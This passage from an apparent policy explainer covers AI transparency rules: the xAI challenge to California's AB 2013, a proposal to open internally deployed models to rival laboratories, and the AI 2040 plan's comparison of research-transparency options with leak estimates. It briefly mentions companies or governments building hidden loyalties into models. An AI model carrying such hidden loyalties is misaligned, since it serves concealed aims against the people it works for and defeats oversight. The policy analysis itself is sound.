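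A current case may show which test applies to AI. xAI sued over AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge applied the middle test and refused to suspend the law, though he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim. xAI appealed, and in July CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* said a ruling was expected later in the year. A ruling that applied the strictest test and struck down AB 2013 could endanger nearly any disclosure law, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

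Confidential reports are also safer from legal challenge, but not immune to it. The same appeals court blocked a California law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children, because it forced companies to give opinions on harmful content. The state could demand those assessments but did not publish them. By that reasoning, a duty to report compute and test scores is easier to defend than SB 53's duty to submit summaries of catastrophic risk, which depend on judgement. But numbers are easy to misread without explanation, so a law may have to require the figures and let the company choose whether to explain them.

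### Opening models to rival laboratories

All these arrangements are meant to keep the information among a few trusted people. A proposal called internal model transparency would instead require any laboratory that deploys a model internally to let researchers at other laboratories use it. The weights and training method would stay secret.

The aim is to make automated research less profitable. Suppose a laboratory builds a model that makes its research 1.5 times as fast. If it keeps the model to itself for a year, it makes 18 months of progress while its rival makes 12, so the first laboratory's lead grows by six months. If both can use the model, both make 18 months of progress and the lead doesn't grow. The first laboratory then has less reason to pay for the next model, and might wait for its rival to build one.

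A regulator would not have to judge whether any model was dangerous, and a company could not easily use a secret model to get far ahead of the others. Rivals' safety researchers could also test models like the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

The main objection, by the same arithmetic, is that the industry as a whole speeds up in that first year, because the rival goes at 1.5 times its old speed. The industry slows down later only if laboratories cut their investment enough, but customers pay a great deal for good coding models, which gives laboratories another reason to build them. Bringing weaker companies back into the race would also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

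Laboratories could cheat by serving a weakened version or charging an absurdly high price. They could train their own models on a rival's answers, which would give away part of the advance after all. Thousands more people would have access to models with strong hacking skills. Officials would still need to know which models each laboratory was using, so the proposal depends on the reporting and inspection it might seem to replace. It seems worth a small trial with safety researchers, but it is unproven as a way to slow the race.

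AI 2040, a plan from the AI Futures Project, goes much further. It assumes that the United States and China have agreed to limit AI research and to inspect each other's data centres, and it compares four ways to handle the research done there.

| Option | What leaves the research site | Estimated share of algorithms that leak | How well the public can check safety claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, but not model weights | About 67% | Very well |
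| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, finished models, and staff who come and go | About 47% | Depends on the redactions |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only; staff and auditors stay inside | About 14% | Not at all |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nothing new | Not applicable | No new claims to check |

The plan favours total research transparency, mainly because officials would otherwise have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate. Publication would also remove the reward for finding a secret method, and make it harder for a company or government to build hidden loyalties into a model. To protect model weights, the plan would limit data leaving a site to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, but a two-page description of a new training method would take less than a hundredth of a second.

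Whether to make the information public depends on whether badly informed regulation or secret projects are the greater danger. The plan favors publication because it treats badly informed regulation as the greater one. That position is much harder to defend without the treaty, because American laboratories would be giving their methods to competitors in countries that had promised nothing. The plan also acknowledges that if every result were public, companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

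Filtered transparency is closest to METR's work at Anthropic, where outsiders see research and publish a redacted account. The leak estimates are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts, but they expect almost half of all algorithms to leak under this option, mainly through what researchers remember when they go home. Redacting the reports would not prevent those leaks.
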